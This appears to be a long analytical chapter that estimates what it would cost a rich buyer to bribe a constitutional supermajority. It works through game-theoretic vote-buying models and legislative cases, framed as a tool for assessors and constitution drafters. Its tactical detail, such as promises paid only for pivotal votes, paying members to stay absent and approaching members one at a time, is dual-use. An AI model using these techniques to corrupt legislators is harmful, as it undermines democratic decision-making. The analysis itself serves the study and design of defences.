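# Can a Constitutional Supermajority Be Bought? How to Estimate the Price, Recognise the Payments and Choose Defences

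## What an amendment rule counts, and the ways votes are obtained

Most countries make it harder to amend the constitution than to pass an ordinary law, usually by requiring a supermajority, a set share of the votes above one half. In *Constitutional Amendment Procedures*, a primer for people who draft constitutions, Böckenförde (2017) gives three-fifths and two-thirds as the most common thresholds. He explains that a government normally controls a bare majority but usually has to bargain with the opposition to reach two-thirds, so an amendment that passes should have support well beyond the governing party.

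That reasoning assumes that the extra members vote yes because they have come to accept the amendment. They might also vote yes because someone paid them, did their district a favour or frightened them. Before considering the price, anyone judging whether a supermajority rule would hold against a very rich person, firm or state therefore needs to know exactly which votes the buyer would need and how the buyer could get them.

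### Whose votes count

Whether an amendment passes can depend on whether the required two-thirds is a share of the votes cast or of the total membership. Böckenförde imagines a body of 100 members in which 60 vote for an amendment, 20 vote against and 20 abstain. If the constitution requires two-thirds of the votes cast, the amendment passes with 75 per cent of the 80 votes cast. If it requires two-thirds of the total membership, the amendment fails because it needs 67 votes, and every abstention or empty seat has the same effect as a vote against.

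South Korea's constitution has a rule of that second kind. In 2018 President Moon Jae-in proposed an amendment to allow presidents a second term, and only 114 of 288 legislators took part in the vote, as the political scientist George Tsebelis recounts in *The Landscape of Constitutional Amendments* (2025). The others defeated the proposal by not voting. An amendment in Puntland, a state within Somalia, failed in a similar way in November 2026. According to Axadle's *Puntland Parliament Rejects Constitutional Amendment Related to 2029 Elections*, 40 members voted yes and 16 voted no. The amendment won 71 per cent of the votes cast but needed a fixed 44 votes.

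India's Article 368, reproduced in the Ministry of External Affairs' *Amendment of the Constitution*, combines the two bases. Each house must approve an amendment by two-thirds of the members present and voting and by a majority of its total membership. Belgium's Article 195, reproduced in ConstitutionNet's *Constitutional Provisions requiring the straight or indirect involvement of the people*, instead sets a quorum of two-thirds of the members and requires two-thirds of the votes to be in favour. *Appendix II* of Tsebelis's book lists the rules in about a hundred democracies. More than half of them include a two-thirds requirement, often with a note that the base is the whole membership.

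Many constitutions also require the consent of a second chamber, which can be a real obstacle. A proposal to put gun rights into the Czech constitution passed the lower house by a large margin, then fell seven votes short of three-fifths in the Senate. It succeeded in 2021, after the Social Democrats shrank from 25 senators to three. In India, Business Standard's *When Parliament said no* lists two bills, from 1970 and 1989, that the lower house passed and the upper house defeated. The obstacle mostly disappears where the two houses vote together, as they do in Bhutan, because a large lower house can outvote a small upper one.

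Ratification adds voters outside the national legislature. An amendment to the United States constitution needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. India requires ratification only for amendments on certain subjects, including the states' representation in Parliament. The Constitution (132nd Amendment) Bill, which enlarges the lower house and reserves a third of its seats for women, needs ratification. Both houses passed it in the first week of December 2026, and IANS's *Rajya Sabha asks states to ratify constitution 132nd Amendment Bill 2026* (2026) reported afterwards that at least half of the state legislatures still had to approve it before the President could assent.

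The protection a rule gives depends on members' preferences as well as on the number of votes required. In *An Institutional Approach to Constitutional Rigidity*, another chapter of his book, Tsebelis uses the "core" of a constitution, which is the set of provisions that nobody can amend given the rule and the preferences of the people voting. If seven legislators are lined up from left to right and an amendment needs five votes, any provision between the third and the fifth legislator is safe, because at least three members will oppose moving it in either direction. If an amendment needs six votes, the safe range runs from the second legislator to the sixth.

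Tsebelis shows that requiring another body's consent never shrinks the core, and that adding an alternative route to amendment never enlarges it. A buyer with two routes will take the cheaper one, so an estimate for one route alone may be too high. In Spain, for example, an amendment can pass with three-fifths of each house, or with two-thirds of the lower house and an absolute majority of the Senate.

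### The arithmetic of absence

When a constitution requires two-thirds of those voting, an amendment passes if the yes votes (Y) are at least twice the no votes (N), or Y ≥ 2N. If 40 vote against, it needs 80 votes in favour, so with 60 it is 20 short.

A buyer can close that gap by converting opponents or by persuading them to stay away. Each conversion adds one to Y and takes one from N, which closes the gap by three, so seven conversions are enough and the result is 67 to 33. Each absence takes one from N and leaves Y unchanged, which closes the gap by two, or two-thirds as much as a conversion. The buyer therefore needs ten absences, for a result of 60 to 30.

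An absence is worth a fraction of a conversion equal to the required share of votes. If that share is q, the amendment passes when (1 − q)Y ≥ qN, where Y and N are the numbers of yes and no votes. Converting a no voter to yes raises the left side by 1 − q and lowers the right side by q, a total change of 1. Keeping a no voter away only lowers the right side by q. An absence is therefore worth 0.6 of a conversion under a three-fifths rule and 0.75 under a three-quarters rule. Raising the threshold makes the buyer's task harder, but it also brings the value of an absence closer to that of a conversion.

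The base of the count changes all this, as the same house of 100 members, split 60 to 40, makes plain:

| Rule | Opponents to convert | Opponents to keep away instead | Fewest yes votes that could ever be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of all members | 7 | No number is enough | 67 |
| Two-thirds of those voting | 7 | 10 | No fixed minimum |
| Two-thirds of those voting, and more than half of all members (India) | 7 | 10 | 51 |
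| Two-thirds of those voting, with two-thirds of members present (Belgium) | 7 | 10 | 45, if everyone present votes |

Under the Belgian rule, absence can also work against the buyer. If all 40 opponents walk out, the 60 remaining members are too few for a quorum, so the amendment cannot pass.

Absences probably cost a buyer less than votes. Every legislator has a reserve price, the least they would accept to vote against their own preference. A recorded yes vote may end a member's career in their own party, whereas a member who misses the division can blame an illness or a late flight. In the house above, ten absences cost less than seven conversions whenever an absence costs less than 70 per cent of a conversion. In that case, an assessor who prices only the conversions will overstate the capture cost, the total a buyer must spend to be sure the measure passes.

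Margins this thin do occur. In September 1970 India's upper house, the Rajya Sabha, voted 149 to 75 for a bill to abolish the privileges of the former princes, one short of the 150 votes it needed out of 224 (Verma 2026, *Constitution amendment bills that got a second chance*). The bill would have passed if one opponent had been absent, because 149 votes are enough when 223 members vote.

The vote on the 132nd Amendment Bill in the lower house, the Lok Sabha, shows how much absence and cross-voting (voting against one's own party's instruction) can matter together. The bill passed on 1 December 2026 by 363 to 166, with one abstention. It needed 353 votes, two-thirds of the 529 members who voted yes or no, so the abstention did not count. Mohan, in *Govt's push for a new electoral map passes Lok Sabha test*, reported Opposition complaints that half a dozen members had been unable to vote,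 for reasons ranging from illness to imprisonment, and that at least as many Opposition members had crossed over.

Twice 166 is 332, so the bill had 31 to spare on the scale used above. If six absentees had come and voted no, and six cross-voters had stayed with their parties, that would have used up 30 of the 31 (six times two, plus six times three). The bill would still have passed, by 357 to 178, but a seventh cross-voter staying with their party would have defeated it. The absences were therefore worth investigating, although the count can't show whether anyone arranged them, since a genuine illness has the same effect on the total as a bribe.

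Even reporters who follow Parliament closely can easily use the wrong base. When the Rajya Sabha passed the same bill two days later by 177 to 65, Hindustan Times' *In Rajya Sabha vote, govt gets support of non-NDA parties* gave the number needed as 163. That is two-thirds of the house's 244 seats, rounded up. The correct number was 162, which is two-thirds of the 242 members who voted, also rounded up.

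### Why not require more votes?

A nine-tenths majority should be harder to buy than a two-thirds majority. The classic work on why constitutions stop short of requiring nine-tenths is *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock. In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they ask which voting rule someone would choose before knowing whether they will be on the winning or losing side of later decisions.

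A person choosing a decision rule faces two costs. External costs are the harms a person suffers from decisions he or she did not agree to. They are highest when any single member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order street repairs at the expense of all taxpayers. Everyone orders too much, because each pays only a small part of the bill. External costs fall as the rule requires more people to agree, and reach zero at unanimity, when everyone has accepted every decision. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the number who must agree, steeply near unanimity. The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

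People will therefore want a stricter rule for decisions that could do severe damage, such as confiscating property, and this is the economic case for making constitutions harder to change than ordinary laws. The 51 per cent threshold is not special, and by the same logic neither is two-thirds. Böckenförde likewise calls the usual fractions somewhat arbitrary.

In a later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock explain why agreement becomes so difficult near unanimity, which matters directly to vote buyers. If a rule requires fewer than all members, the others can replace anyone who asks too much. If it requires everyone, each member's consent is essential, so any member can hold out for the whole gain. They think the consent of 80 per cent is much easier to secure than the consent of 100 per cent.

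A buyer benefits from the same freedom to go elsewhere. In the house split 60 to 40, a buyer who needs seven converts has 33 spare opponents to turn to. A nine-tenths rule would require 30 converts and leave only ten to spare. A higher threshold therefore increases the number of votes a buyer needs and weakens competition among potential sellers. The formulas for a buyer with and without a rival give the resulting increase in price.

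The theory gives less support to the idea that a bought majority protects people. External costs fall as the threshold rises because more people must find the decision acceptable. If a buyer pays 67 of 100 members to accept an amendment, those 67 may be no worse off, but the other 33 and the voters all 100 represent have gained nothing from the size of the majority. Buchanan and Tullock do not regard trade in votes as bad in itself, and argue that it can leave people better off. But they warn that their analysis has little relevance to a society in which one predictable coalition has a clear advantage from the start. A dominant buyer whom everyone can identify in advance comes close to that case.

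### Four ways of obtaining a vote

A buyer can obtain a legislator's vote by giving the member a personal benefit, such as cash, a public office, a job after politics, the settlement of a debt or a contract for a relative's firm.

A buyer can instead benefit the constituents or party the member depends on, for example with a hospital for the district or with campaign money or ministries for the party. The member gains indirectly and may honestly say that the vote served the voters. Both these benefits and personal payments are side payments, meaning things of value given for a vote, apart from the merits of the measure.

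Benefits can also be written into the measure itself. When an earlier version of India's bill was about to fail in April 2026, the home minister, Amit Shah, offered on the floor to return within an hour with a text guaranteeing every state 50 per cent more seats if the Opposition would support it. Hindustan Times' *As Parliament reconvenes, a look back at what parties said* reports that an Opposition leader refused, saying his side did not trust the government. Opposition parties had also objected that the government's assurances were only verbal. The text of the December bill included the 50 per cent increase. A written benefit is more dependable for the seller than a promise, and because it is public, it is also easier to trace.

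Benefits to constituents and benefits in the measure can be hard to separate. The New Indian Express' *With Rajya Sabha nod, Parliament passes Delimitation Bill linked to women's reservation* (2026) reports that the Biju Janata Dal, a party from Odisha, announced its support after the government agreed to give the state 32 seats. The DMK, from Tamil Nadu, came round to supporting it after its leader secured written commitments on that state's share of seats. Both concessions went to a state's voters and concerned the subject of the bill. An assessor should also be careful about inferring that the government needed the votes it won this way. The DMK had eight of the 177 yes votes in the Rajya Sabha, and the bill would have passed even if all eight had voted no.

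Pressure works by making legislators fear a loss. During the December debate the Leader of the Opposition, Rahul Gandhi, alleged that party leaders had told him of threats to themselves, their businesses and their children. He also alleged that the authorities had grounded a member's aircraft at Nagpur to stop him voting. Shah denied the allegation about the aircraft, and Supriya Sule, whom Gandhi had named as one of those threatened, said this was untrue. Pressure is hard to include in a price estimate because a threat that succeeds may cost almost nothing to make. Sometimes no threat is needed, as when legislators fear what a large employer would do if they refused.

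### The order of the questions

An assessor who has established what the rule counts can take the remaining questions in this order:

1. What would the necessary votes cost a buyer whom nobody opposes?
2. How does the cost change if a rival can pay for votes on the other side?
3. Has anyone traded votes through a package deal, in which several measures pass together and each brings its own supporters?
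4. Do individual members sell their votes, or do party leaders sell them in blocks?
5. Could dependence on the buyer's investment, jobs or services move votes without any payment?
6. How does the estimate compare with known cases: the parliamentary unions of 1707 and 1800, amendments that kept presidents in office, the sale of US Senate seats, and the legislatures that business captured after communism?
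7. Which votes should be secret, so that a seller cannot prove to a buyer how he or she voted?
8. Where does fair compensation for a loss end and bribery begin?
9. Would the rule still hold if the buyer's wealth came from a decisive lead in artificial intelligence?

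## Estimate the price when the buyer has no rival

The assessor can make a simple estimate of the capture cost by listing the members who oppose the measure in order of reserve price, then adding up the lowest prices until there are enough yes votes. Suppose that 50 members of a house of 100 will vote for an amendment unpaid. The other 50 have reserve prices of 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 50, in whatever unit suits the country.

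A bare majority of 51 votes costs 1. A two-thirds majority takes 67 votes, so the buyer needs the 17 cheapest opponents, who cost 1 + 2 + ... + 17 = 153. A three-quarters majority takes 25 opponents, who cost 325. Buying k opponents costs k(k + 1)/2, so the price rises roughly with the square of the number bought. Going from 67 votes to 75 more than doubles it.

These totals assume the buyer knows each member's price and can pay each one differently. If the 17 learn what the others received and all demand the highest payment, the total cost of 67 votes is 17 × 17 = 289. If the buyer can't tell supporters from opponents and has to offer 17 to anyone who votes yes, the total is 67 × 17 = 1,139. A buyer with good information about members, such as a governing party that counts votes every week, therefore pays far less than an outsider.

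In Snyder's *On Buying Legislatures* (1991), the largest payments go to legislators who are slightly opposed to the buyer's proposal. The model places policies on a line and gives each legislator a favourite point, with a loss that grows with the square of the distance from it. Firm supporters receive nothing because they vote yes anyway, and strong opponents receive nothing because the buyer doesn't need their votes.

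Suppose that members' favourite points are spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5, and that the buyer wants to move policy from 0 to 0.4. Members above 0.2 are closer to the new policy and vote for it unpaid. By Snyder's formula, a member at 0.1 costs 0.08 and the median member, at 0, costs 0.16, the highest price the buyer has to pay for a simple majority. For two-thirds, the buyer must also pay members down to about −0.17, where the price reaches 0.29, and the total is about 3.4 times as large. Under a two-thirds rule, an investigator should therefore look for the best-paid member about a third of the way in from the hostile end of the house, not at the median.

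### Two kinds of loss in one reserve price

A member's reserve price can include two losses. One is the harm the member suffers if the measure passes, however he or she voted. The other is the loss from voting for it, such as angry constituents or a bad conscience, which the member bears even if the measure fails. A buyer always has to compensate the member for the loss from voting, but has to compensate for the harm from the measure only if the member's vote might change the result.

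*Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) shows how far a buyer can exploit this by rewarding decisive votes differently from others. A draft of the article (Dal Bó, 2004) gives the example of three neighbours who own a green area together. A developer wants to buy it cheaply and build houses on it, and needs two of their three votes. Suppose each neighbour would lose 100 if the sale went through. The developer promises each of them a penny for a yes vote, and a further 100 if that vote is decisive.

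| How the other two vote | If this neighbour votes no | If this neighbour votes yes |
|---|---|---|
| Both no | No sale: 0 | No sale: gains a penny |
| One yes, one no | No sale: 0 | Sale: loses 100, receives 100 and a penny |
| Both yes | Sale: loses 100 | Sale: loses 100, gains a penny |

Voting yes leaves a neighbour a penny better off in every row, so each votes yes whatever the others do. The sale passes by three votes to none. Only two votes were needed, so nobody's vote was pivotal. The neighbours have lost 300 between them, and the developer owes three pennies. Talking beforehand doesn't help, because a neighbour who has promised to vote no still gains a penny by voting yes.

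Dal Bó's result holds for a committee of any size and any majority rule short of unanimity. The buyer needs only one vote more than the threshold. In the house of 100 with a two-thirds rule, suppose the reserve prices consist entirely of harm from the amendment. If the buyer makes these promises to the 18 cheapest opponents, the amendment gets 68 votes, none of them pivotal, and the buyer pays 18 pennies. With promises to only 17, the amendment would get exactly 67 votes, all pivotal, and the buyer would owe 153.

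Under unanimity every vote is pivotal, so the buyer has to pay all 50 opponents in full, which comes to 1,275.

The scheme also works only if members believe that the buyer would pay for a pivotal vote. Dal Bó finds this plausible for a large corporation that deals with one legislature after another and wants a reputation for keeping its word. The buyer doesn't have to trust the members, who make no commitment and vote yes out of self-interest. But the buyer must be able to see how everyone voted to know whose vote was pivotal. If the developer could see only the result, or could make payment depend only on a neighbour's own vote, it would have to fully compensate two of the three neighbours. The members must also be unable to make binding agreements to punish one another for voting yes.

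A promise is also worth little if the buyer couldn't afford to keep it. If one of the 18 changed sides, the other 17 votes would become pivotal, and the buyer would owe up to 2 + 3 + ... + 18 = 170, the total if the cheapest member left. A buyer who hopes to spend almost nothing therefore still needs about 170 in reserve, which is slightly more than the simple estimate but easily within a very rich buyer's means.

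Dal Bó adds a loss that each member suffers merely by voting yes, which is harder for the buyer to avoid paying for. The buyer can pay all three neighbours for that loss alone, or pay two of them for both that loss and the loss from the sale. If each neighbour would lose 100 from the sale and 10 from voting yes, the first method costs 30 and the second 220. In the house of 100, suppose a third of every reserve price covers the loss from being seen to vote yes. Promises to the 18 cheapest opponents would then cost 57. If the whole of every reserve price covers that loss, the buyer is back to paying 153. An assessor therefore needs to ask what members would lose by voting yes on an amendment that was going to pass anyway.

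As a remedy, Dal Bó also considers letting members vote secretly, before the main vote, on whether to require unanimity. If all three neighbours must agree to the change, the developer can stop it by fully compensating one of them. If any one neighbour can demand unanimity, the developer has to compensate all three. He accepts that a real committee could hardly function if every member had that power, because each could veto any proposal.

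### Ordinary bribes offered in the open

Dal Bó concedes that such intricate promises may be hard to communicate quickly and safely. Louis-Sidois and Musolff (2024), in *Buying voters with uncertain instrumental preferences*, consider only simpler ones. The buyer in their model makes public offers before the vote, and each member's payment depends only on whether that member votes yes. Every member would prefer the measure to fail, but none knows how much the others dislike it.

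Louis-Sidois and Musolff look for the cheapest offers that make the measure certain to pass in every equilibrium, meaning every pattern of voting in which no member could gain by changing only his or her own vote. They require this because they assume that members settle on whichever equilibrium gives the measure the worst chance. If passing in one equilibrium were enough, the price would often be close to zero. When everybody votes yes for a token payment and there are votes to spare, no single member can stop the measure, so nobody has a reason to change.

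Their example is a committee of three in which two votes are enough. Each member would lose between 0 and 1 if the measure passed, with every amount equally likely. If the buyer pays only two members, each knows the measure will fail without their vote, and a member whose loss is close to 1 will refuse any smaller payment. The buyer therefore has to offer each of them 1, a total of 2.

If the buyer pays all three, a member's vote matters only when exactly one of the other two votes yes. Suppose members vote yes if their loss is below some cutoff v. The chance that exactly one of the other two votes yes is then 2v(1 − v), so a member whose loss is exactly v has an expected loss of v × 2v(1 − v) from voting yes. This is at most 8/27, when v is 2/3. If the buyer offers each member slightly more than 8/27, the payment exceeds this expected loss at every cutoff, so everyone votes yes. The total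 is slightly more than 8/9, less than half the price of buying two.

For larger committees, let n be the number of members and m the number of votes required. Louis-Sidois and Musolff prove that the cheapest set of equal bribes includes at least 3m/2 − 1 members, or all n if that is fewer. In a house of 100, a majority of 51 takes at least 76 bribes. For 67 votes the formula gives 99.5, so the buyer pays all 100 members. The buyer also pays everyone at any higher threshold, where the usual summary, "50 per cent more bribes than votes", no longer fits because the house has too few members.

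They also prove that the capture cost rises with the threshold when the rule requires more than half of the members. A two-thirds rule therefore costs more to capture than a bare majority, and three-quarters costs more than two-thirds, but the proof doesn't establish how much more. When the rule requires half or fewer, the payment each member needs can fall as the threshold rises. If the rule requires unanimity, the buyer has to pay each member the largest loss that any member could have.

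All this assumes every member is opposed. A real house has supporters, and if they are certain to vote yes, the theorems apply only to the opponents. In the house split 50 to 50, the buyer needs 17 of the 50 opponents for a two-thirds majority, so the minimum is 25 bribes instead of 100. The proof that a higher threshold costs more applies to this house only when the threshold is at least 76 votes, because the buyer then needs more than half of the opponents.

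When losses are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, the two economists give exact prices. If everyone votes at once, the total price is the maximum loss, times m, times the chance that exactly m of n members vote yes when each does so with probability m/n. If members vote in turn, it is the maximum loss times n/(n − m + 1). The table applies these formulas to the 50 opponents, with losses between 0 and 50, and compares the results with the simple ranking.

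| Yes votes required, of 100 | Ranking: known prices, paid in full | Open offers, simultaneous vote | Open offers, members vote in turn | Secret offers, simultaneous vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 19 | 50 | 50 |
| 67 | 153 | 101 | 74 | 850 |
| 75 | 325 | 140 | 96 | 1,250 |
| 100 | 1,275 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 |

At 51 votes, a buyer who doesn't know the members' losses pays more than the ranking suggests. At 67 and 75, the buyer pays less, because each member's vote is unlikely to decide the outcome. Under simultaneous voting with open offers, the 50 opponents accept about 2 each for a two-thirds majority, although they lose 25 each on average from the amendment. Raising the threshold from 67 to 75 increases the price by about 40 per cent, whereas in the ranking the price more than doubles. The figures for simultaneous voting could even be too high, because they assume equal bribes,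 which Louis-Sidois and Musolff show to be cheapest only in some very small committees. For other spreads of losses, they found an example where unequal bribes cost less.

Voting in turn lowers the price in large houses because early voters leave it to later ones to defeat the measure. The payments to the last 34 opponents have to add up to 50, the largest possible loss, so each gets about 1.5, and the others accept the same. A small committee has too few later voters to rely on, so with three members, voting in turn raises the price from 8/9 to 1.5.

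A larger house also gives less protection than the ranking implies. If the house doubles to 200 members and everything else stays in proportion, the ranking's price for two-thirds doubles to 306. With open offers and a simultaneous vote, the price rises only from 101 to 143. If members vote in turn, it barely changes, from 74 to 75.

Secret offers cost far more than public ones, because members have no reason to believe a buyer who claims to have paid more people than necessary. The buyer would save money by approaching only the 17 members needed, and each of them would know that the amendment depended on their vote and ask for the maximum. Buyers therefore have a reason to use benefits they can lawfully announce, such as investment in members' districts, and investigators have reason not to dismiss an offer because it was made openly.

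*Collusion-Proof Vote Buying* (Louis-Sidois and Musolff, 2019), an earlier version of the paper, compares this with jury tampering by the American union leader Jimmy Hoffa. According to a former associate, Hoffa tried to reach as many jurors as he could, one juror settled for help with a promotion, and Hoffa kept making offers after another juror had reported him. The parallel is loose because a federal jury must be unanimous to convict, so one bought juror was enough to prevent a conviction.

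### Approaching members one at a time

A whip or a president often makes offers to members one at a time. In *Sequential Vote Buying*, Chen and Zápal (2021) model a leader who asks each member in turn to commit to a yes vote in return for a payment due only if the measure passes. If members are patient and the measure can pass without unanimity, the payments are close to zero. Even a tiny offer is worth accepting, because a member who refuses only delays the measure while the leader buys someone else's vote.

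The measure passes only if the leader gains more from it than the combined losses of the least opposed members whose votes it needs. In the house of 100 with a two-thirds rule, those losses come to 153. A leader who gains 200 gets the amendment for almost nothing, while one who gains 100 can't get it. With no rival buyer, the ranking total shows which buyers can succeed but is a poor guide to what they will spend. Raising the threshold to three-quarters also stops buyers who gain between 153 and 325, but not those who gain more.

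Paying in advance makes the leader stronger still. Once the leader has paid the first few members in full, that money can't be recovered, so it is worth buying the rest of the votes needed. When the remaining members see that the leader can replace any of them, they sell their votes for almost nothing.

The leader may also need to start with someone more opposed than in Snyder's model. Suppose the amendment is worth 153.5 to the leader. If the 17th opponent refused, the leader would need the 18th instead, and the attempt would fail because the combined losses would be 154. The 17th could therefore hold out for a high price. The leader avoids this by approaching the 18th first, after which nobody is essential.

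### Why is lobbying so cheap?

Gordon Tullock asked why there is so little money in American politics, given how much government decisions are worth to the people who seek them. Dal Bó cites US data in which certain interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent on politics. Economists call this gap the Tullock paradox. The theories above offer an explanation, which is that a vote is cheap when its owner doesn't expect it to change the outcome. Dal Bó adds that capture can stay cheap even if others notice the bargain, provided that entering the contest costs them something.

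Another possibility is that the money isn't buying votes. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, in *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?*, report that only one in four earlier studies supports the idea that contributions buy legislators' votes. After allowing for differences between legislators and between constituencies, they find little relationship between money and votes. They regard giving as a form of political participation, which grows with income. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that lobbyists give selected legislators information and labour for work those legislators already want to do.

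If either account is right, we can't infer the price of a vote from low spending, because nobody sold one. Neither account would help a buyer who is 17 votes short of an amendment, since helping allies doesn't turn a no into a yes. Chen and Zápal point to research in which lobbyists systematically met members of Congress from the opposite side. This fits buying opponents better than helping allies, but the lobbyists may simply have been trying to persuade them. Chen and Zápal also warn against taking a low price as evidence of weak opposition, because the price depends mostly on whether the buyer can replace each seller.

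Legislators who sell their votes in such a market can end up worse off. In a model by Ramseyer and Rasmusen, rational legislators accept bribes worth less than what they lose by accepting them, so they may prefer to suppress bribery altogether.

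## Estimate the price when a rival can bid

Someone usually stands to lose from a constitutional amendment and may pay members to vote against it. The buyer then has to win votes and keep them when this rival makes offers. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) sets out the standard model of this contest, in which the rival bids last.

In their model, each side makes one round of offers. The buyer first promises members money for voting yes. The rival sees those promises and can then offer money for voting no. Members take the better deal, and each side pays only the members who voted its way. Members care about how they vote, not about the result, so the promises to pivotal members described earlier do not apply.

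Let W be the most the rival would spend to stop the measure, and suppose for now that members have no view of their own and vote no if the two sides' offers are equal. In a house of 101, a two-thirds rule requires 68 yes votes. If the buyer pays exactly 68 members, the rival can defeat the measure by winning back any one of them, so the buyer has to promise each of them W, for a total of 68W. If the buyer pays 69 members, the rival has to win back two, so W/2 each is enough and the total falls to 34.5W.

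In general, let the house have n members, let the rule require m votes, and let the buyer pay c members. The rival has to win back c − m + 1 of them and will go for the cheapest. Paying some members more than others would therefore be a waste, and the buyer promises each of them W/(c − m + 1). The total is

cW/(c − m + 1).

If the rival has to win back k members, this equals W + (m − 1)W/k, which falls as k grows. The buyer therefore spends least by buying everyone, for a total of nW/(n − m + 1). In the house of 101 with a two-thirds rule, the rival would then have to win back 34 members, so the buyer pays each member W/34 and spends 2.97W in total.

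A buyer who can't afford that does better to offer nothing, since any smaller offer would lose. *Sequential Legislative Lobbying under Political Certainty* (Le Breton and Zaporozhets, 2010) describes the same all-or-nothing choice. If the buyer can afford the full amount, the rival has no profitable reply and spends nothing. An investigator who finds payments from only one side therefore can't conclude that the buyer had no rival, because the threat of a reply may have set the price.

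### Larger coalitions and stricter rules

Under a given rule, an oversized coalition can cost less than a minimal winning coalition. People often confuse this with the claim that a stricter rule costs no more to satisfy, which is false in this model. The table gives both prices for the house of 101.

| Rule | Yes votes required | Price of a minimal winning coalition | Price of the whole house |
|---|---|---|---|
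| Majority | 51 | 51W | 1.98W |
| Two-thirds | 68 | 68W | 2.97W |
| Three-quarters | 76 | 76W | 3.88W |
| Nine-tenths | 91 | 91W | 9.18W |
| Unanimity | 101 | 101W | 101W |

Moving from a majority to two-thirds raises the price by only about half, and moving to three-quarters roughly doubles it. In a large house the price is close to W divided by the share of members who can block, which gives 2W for a majority, 3W for two-thirds, 4W for three-quarters and 10W for nine-tenths. The price rises steeply only near unanimity.

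The size of the house hardly affects the price. With 1,001 members, a two-thirds majority costs 3.00W instead of 2.97W. The rival's resources matter far more, because the price is proportional to W. If opponents of an amendment could double W by pooling their money, they would raise the price more than a move from a simple majority to two-thirds does. Even the three-quarters rule gives little protection if every possible rival is poor compared with the buyer, as could happen when the buyer is an AI-enriched actor.

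A buyer who fears a counter-offer has a reason to pay for a comfortable margin, so a lopsided result may not show the wide support that constitution drafters expect it to.

### When members have views of their own

Members who object to the measure make a large coalition more expensive, because the buyer must also cover their reserve prices. In the last section's example, 50 of the house's 100 members will vote yes unpaid and the other 50 have reserve prices of 1 to 50. This section adds a rival who would spend up to 100 to stop the amendment.

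The buyer must now pay each opponent in the coalition a reserve price plus a premium large enough to make winning that member back too expensive for the rival. The buyer may also have to pay supporters the premium, depending on how firmly they hold their view. The table shows the lowest total if any supporter would switch for a small sum, and the lowest total if the rival could not afford to sway any supporter.

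| Yes votes required, of 100 | No rival | Rival with 100, wavering supporters | Rival with 100, firm supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1 | 547 | 101 |
| 67 | 153 | 1,036 | 600 |
| 75 | 325 | 1,370 | 928 |

A rival with 100 to spend raises the price of a two-thirds majority from 153 to somewhere between 600 and 1,036. If supporters are wavering, the buyer's best coalition has 81 members, 14 more than necessary, and the buyer pays each of the 50 supporters about 6.7, so an investigator who looked only at members who had changed sides would miss about a third of the money.

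A minimal winning coalition is rarely the cheapest in such a house. If the buyer is paying 67 members and adds a 68th, the rival must win back two members instead of one, which halves the premium each member receives. This saves the buyer money unless the 68th member's reserve price is more than 33 times W. With firm supporters, who need no premium, that threshold falls to eight times W.

The article had a mistake on this point. Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, analysed the model for a legislature with a finite number of members. He found the exact conditions under which the buyer chooses a bare majority or the whole house, and showed that the condition Groseclose and Snyder had thought necessary for a bare majority is not necessary. Groseclose and Snyder (2000), in *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions*, accepted his counterexample and restored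 their result by assuming that the winning buyer leaves some members of the coalition unpaid. They also pointed out that another of Banks's results supports their general claim that minimal winning coalitions should be rare. The correction doesn't affect the cost formula for members without views of their own.

### The same rule makes blocking cheaper

A rich actor may prefer the constitution as it stands, perhaps because it protects a privilege or a monopoly. A high threshold helps this actor. In the house of 101, blocking an amendment takes 51 votes under a majority rule, 34 under two-thirds, 26 under three-quarters and one under unanimity.

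The next table assumes that 80 members of a house of 100 favour an amendment, and that the cheapest supporter would vote no for a payment of 1, the next for 2, and so on. The last column leaves out those preferences and assumes that a rival buyer can respond to the blocker's offers. It shows how much a blocker who offers first must spend, as a multiple of what the amendment is worth to the rival.

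| Yes votes required, of 100 | Supporters a blocker must turn | Price with nobody bidding against the blocker | Multiple needed if a buyer can reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 30 | 465 | 1.96 |
| 67 | 14 | 105 | 1.49 |
| 75 | 6 | 21 | 1.33 |
| 100 | None | 0 | 1.00 |

Raising the threshold from two-thirds to three-quarters cuts the price of blocking from 105 to 21. A blocker who can wait and reply to the buyer's offers needs even less. Under a two-thirds rule, a buyer must spend about three times W, so a defender can stop the amendment with a little over a third of the buyer's budget. Under a three-quarters rule, the defender needs a little over a quarter.

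The base of the count matters here too, but in the opposite direction from the buyer's case. If the rule requires two-thirds of all members, a supporter who stays at home helps the blocker as much as one who votes no, so 14 absences would defeat the amendment. If it requires two-thirds of those voting, an absent supporter is worth only a third of a converted one, and the blocker would need 41. Counting all members therefore stops a buyer from using absences but makes them more useful to a blocker. A drafter has to decide for each provision whether the buyer or the blocker is the greater danger, since the answer may differ between, say, a limit on presidential terms and a clause that protects a particular industry.

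### Several chambers

Myerson and Diermeier (1999), in *Bicameralism and Its Consequences for the Internal Organization of Legislatures*, extended the vote-buying model to measures that more than one chamber must pass. Their hurdle factor is the multiple of W that the first buyer has to spend. For the house of 101, it is 2.97 under a two-thirds rule.

When every chamber has to agree, the hurdle factors add up. The rival needs to break the buyer's coalition in only one chamber and can spend all of W on the weakest one, so the buyer has to protect each chamber against a bid of W. Two chambers of 101 members that each require two-thirds cost 5.94W. If they sit together as one house of 202, the price falls to about 3W.

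A blocker who offers first needs to hold only one chamber and will choose the cheapest. A second chamber therefore doubles the price of passing an amendment without raising the price of blocking one.

The method also covers ratification. In the United States, securing the two-thirds votes in both houses of Congress costs the buyer about 5.9W. Three-quarters of the states must then ratify, so 13 of the 50 can block an amendment. Nearly every state requires two chambers to agree, usually by simple majority, so protecting a state costs about four times what the rival would spend there. A rival would have to break 13 states, so the buyer needs to protect each one against only W/13. That costs about 4W/13 a state, or roughly 15W for all fifty. By this arithmetic, ratification protects the constitution two or three times as much as Congress does, although the estimate is too high if states that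 refuse can vote again and the rival has to keep paying them.

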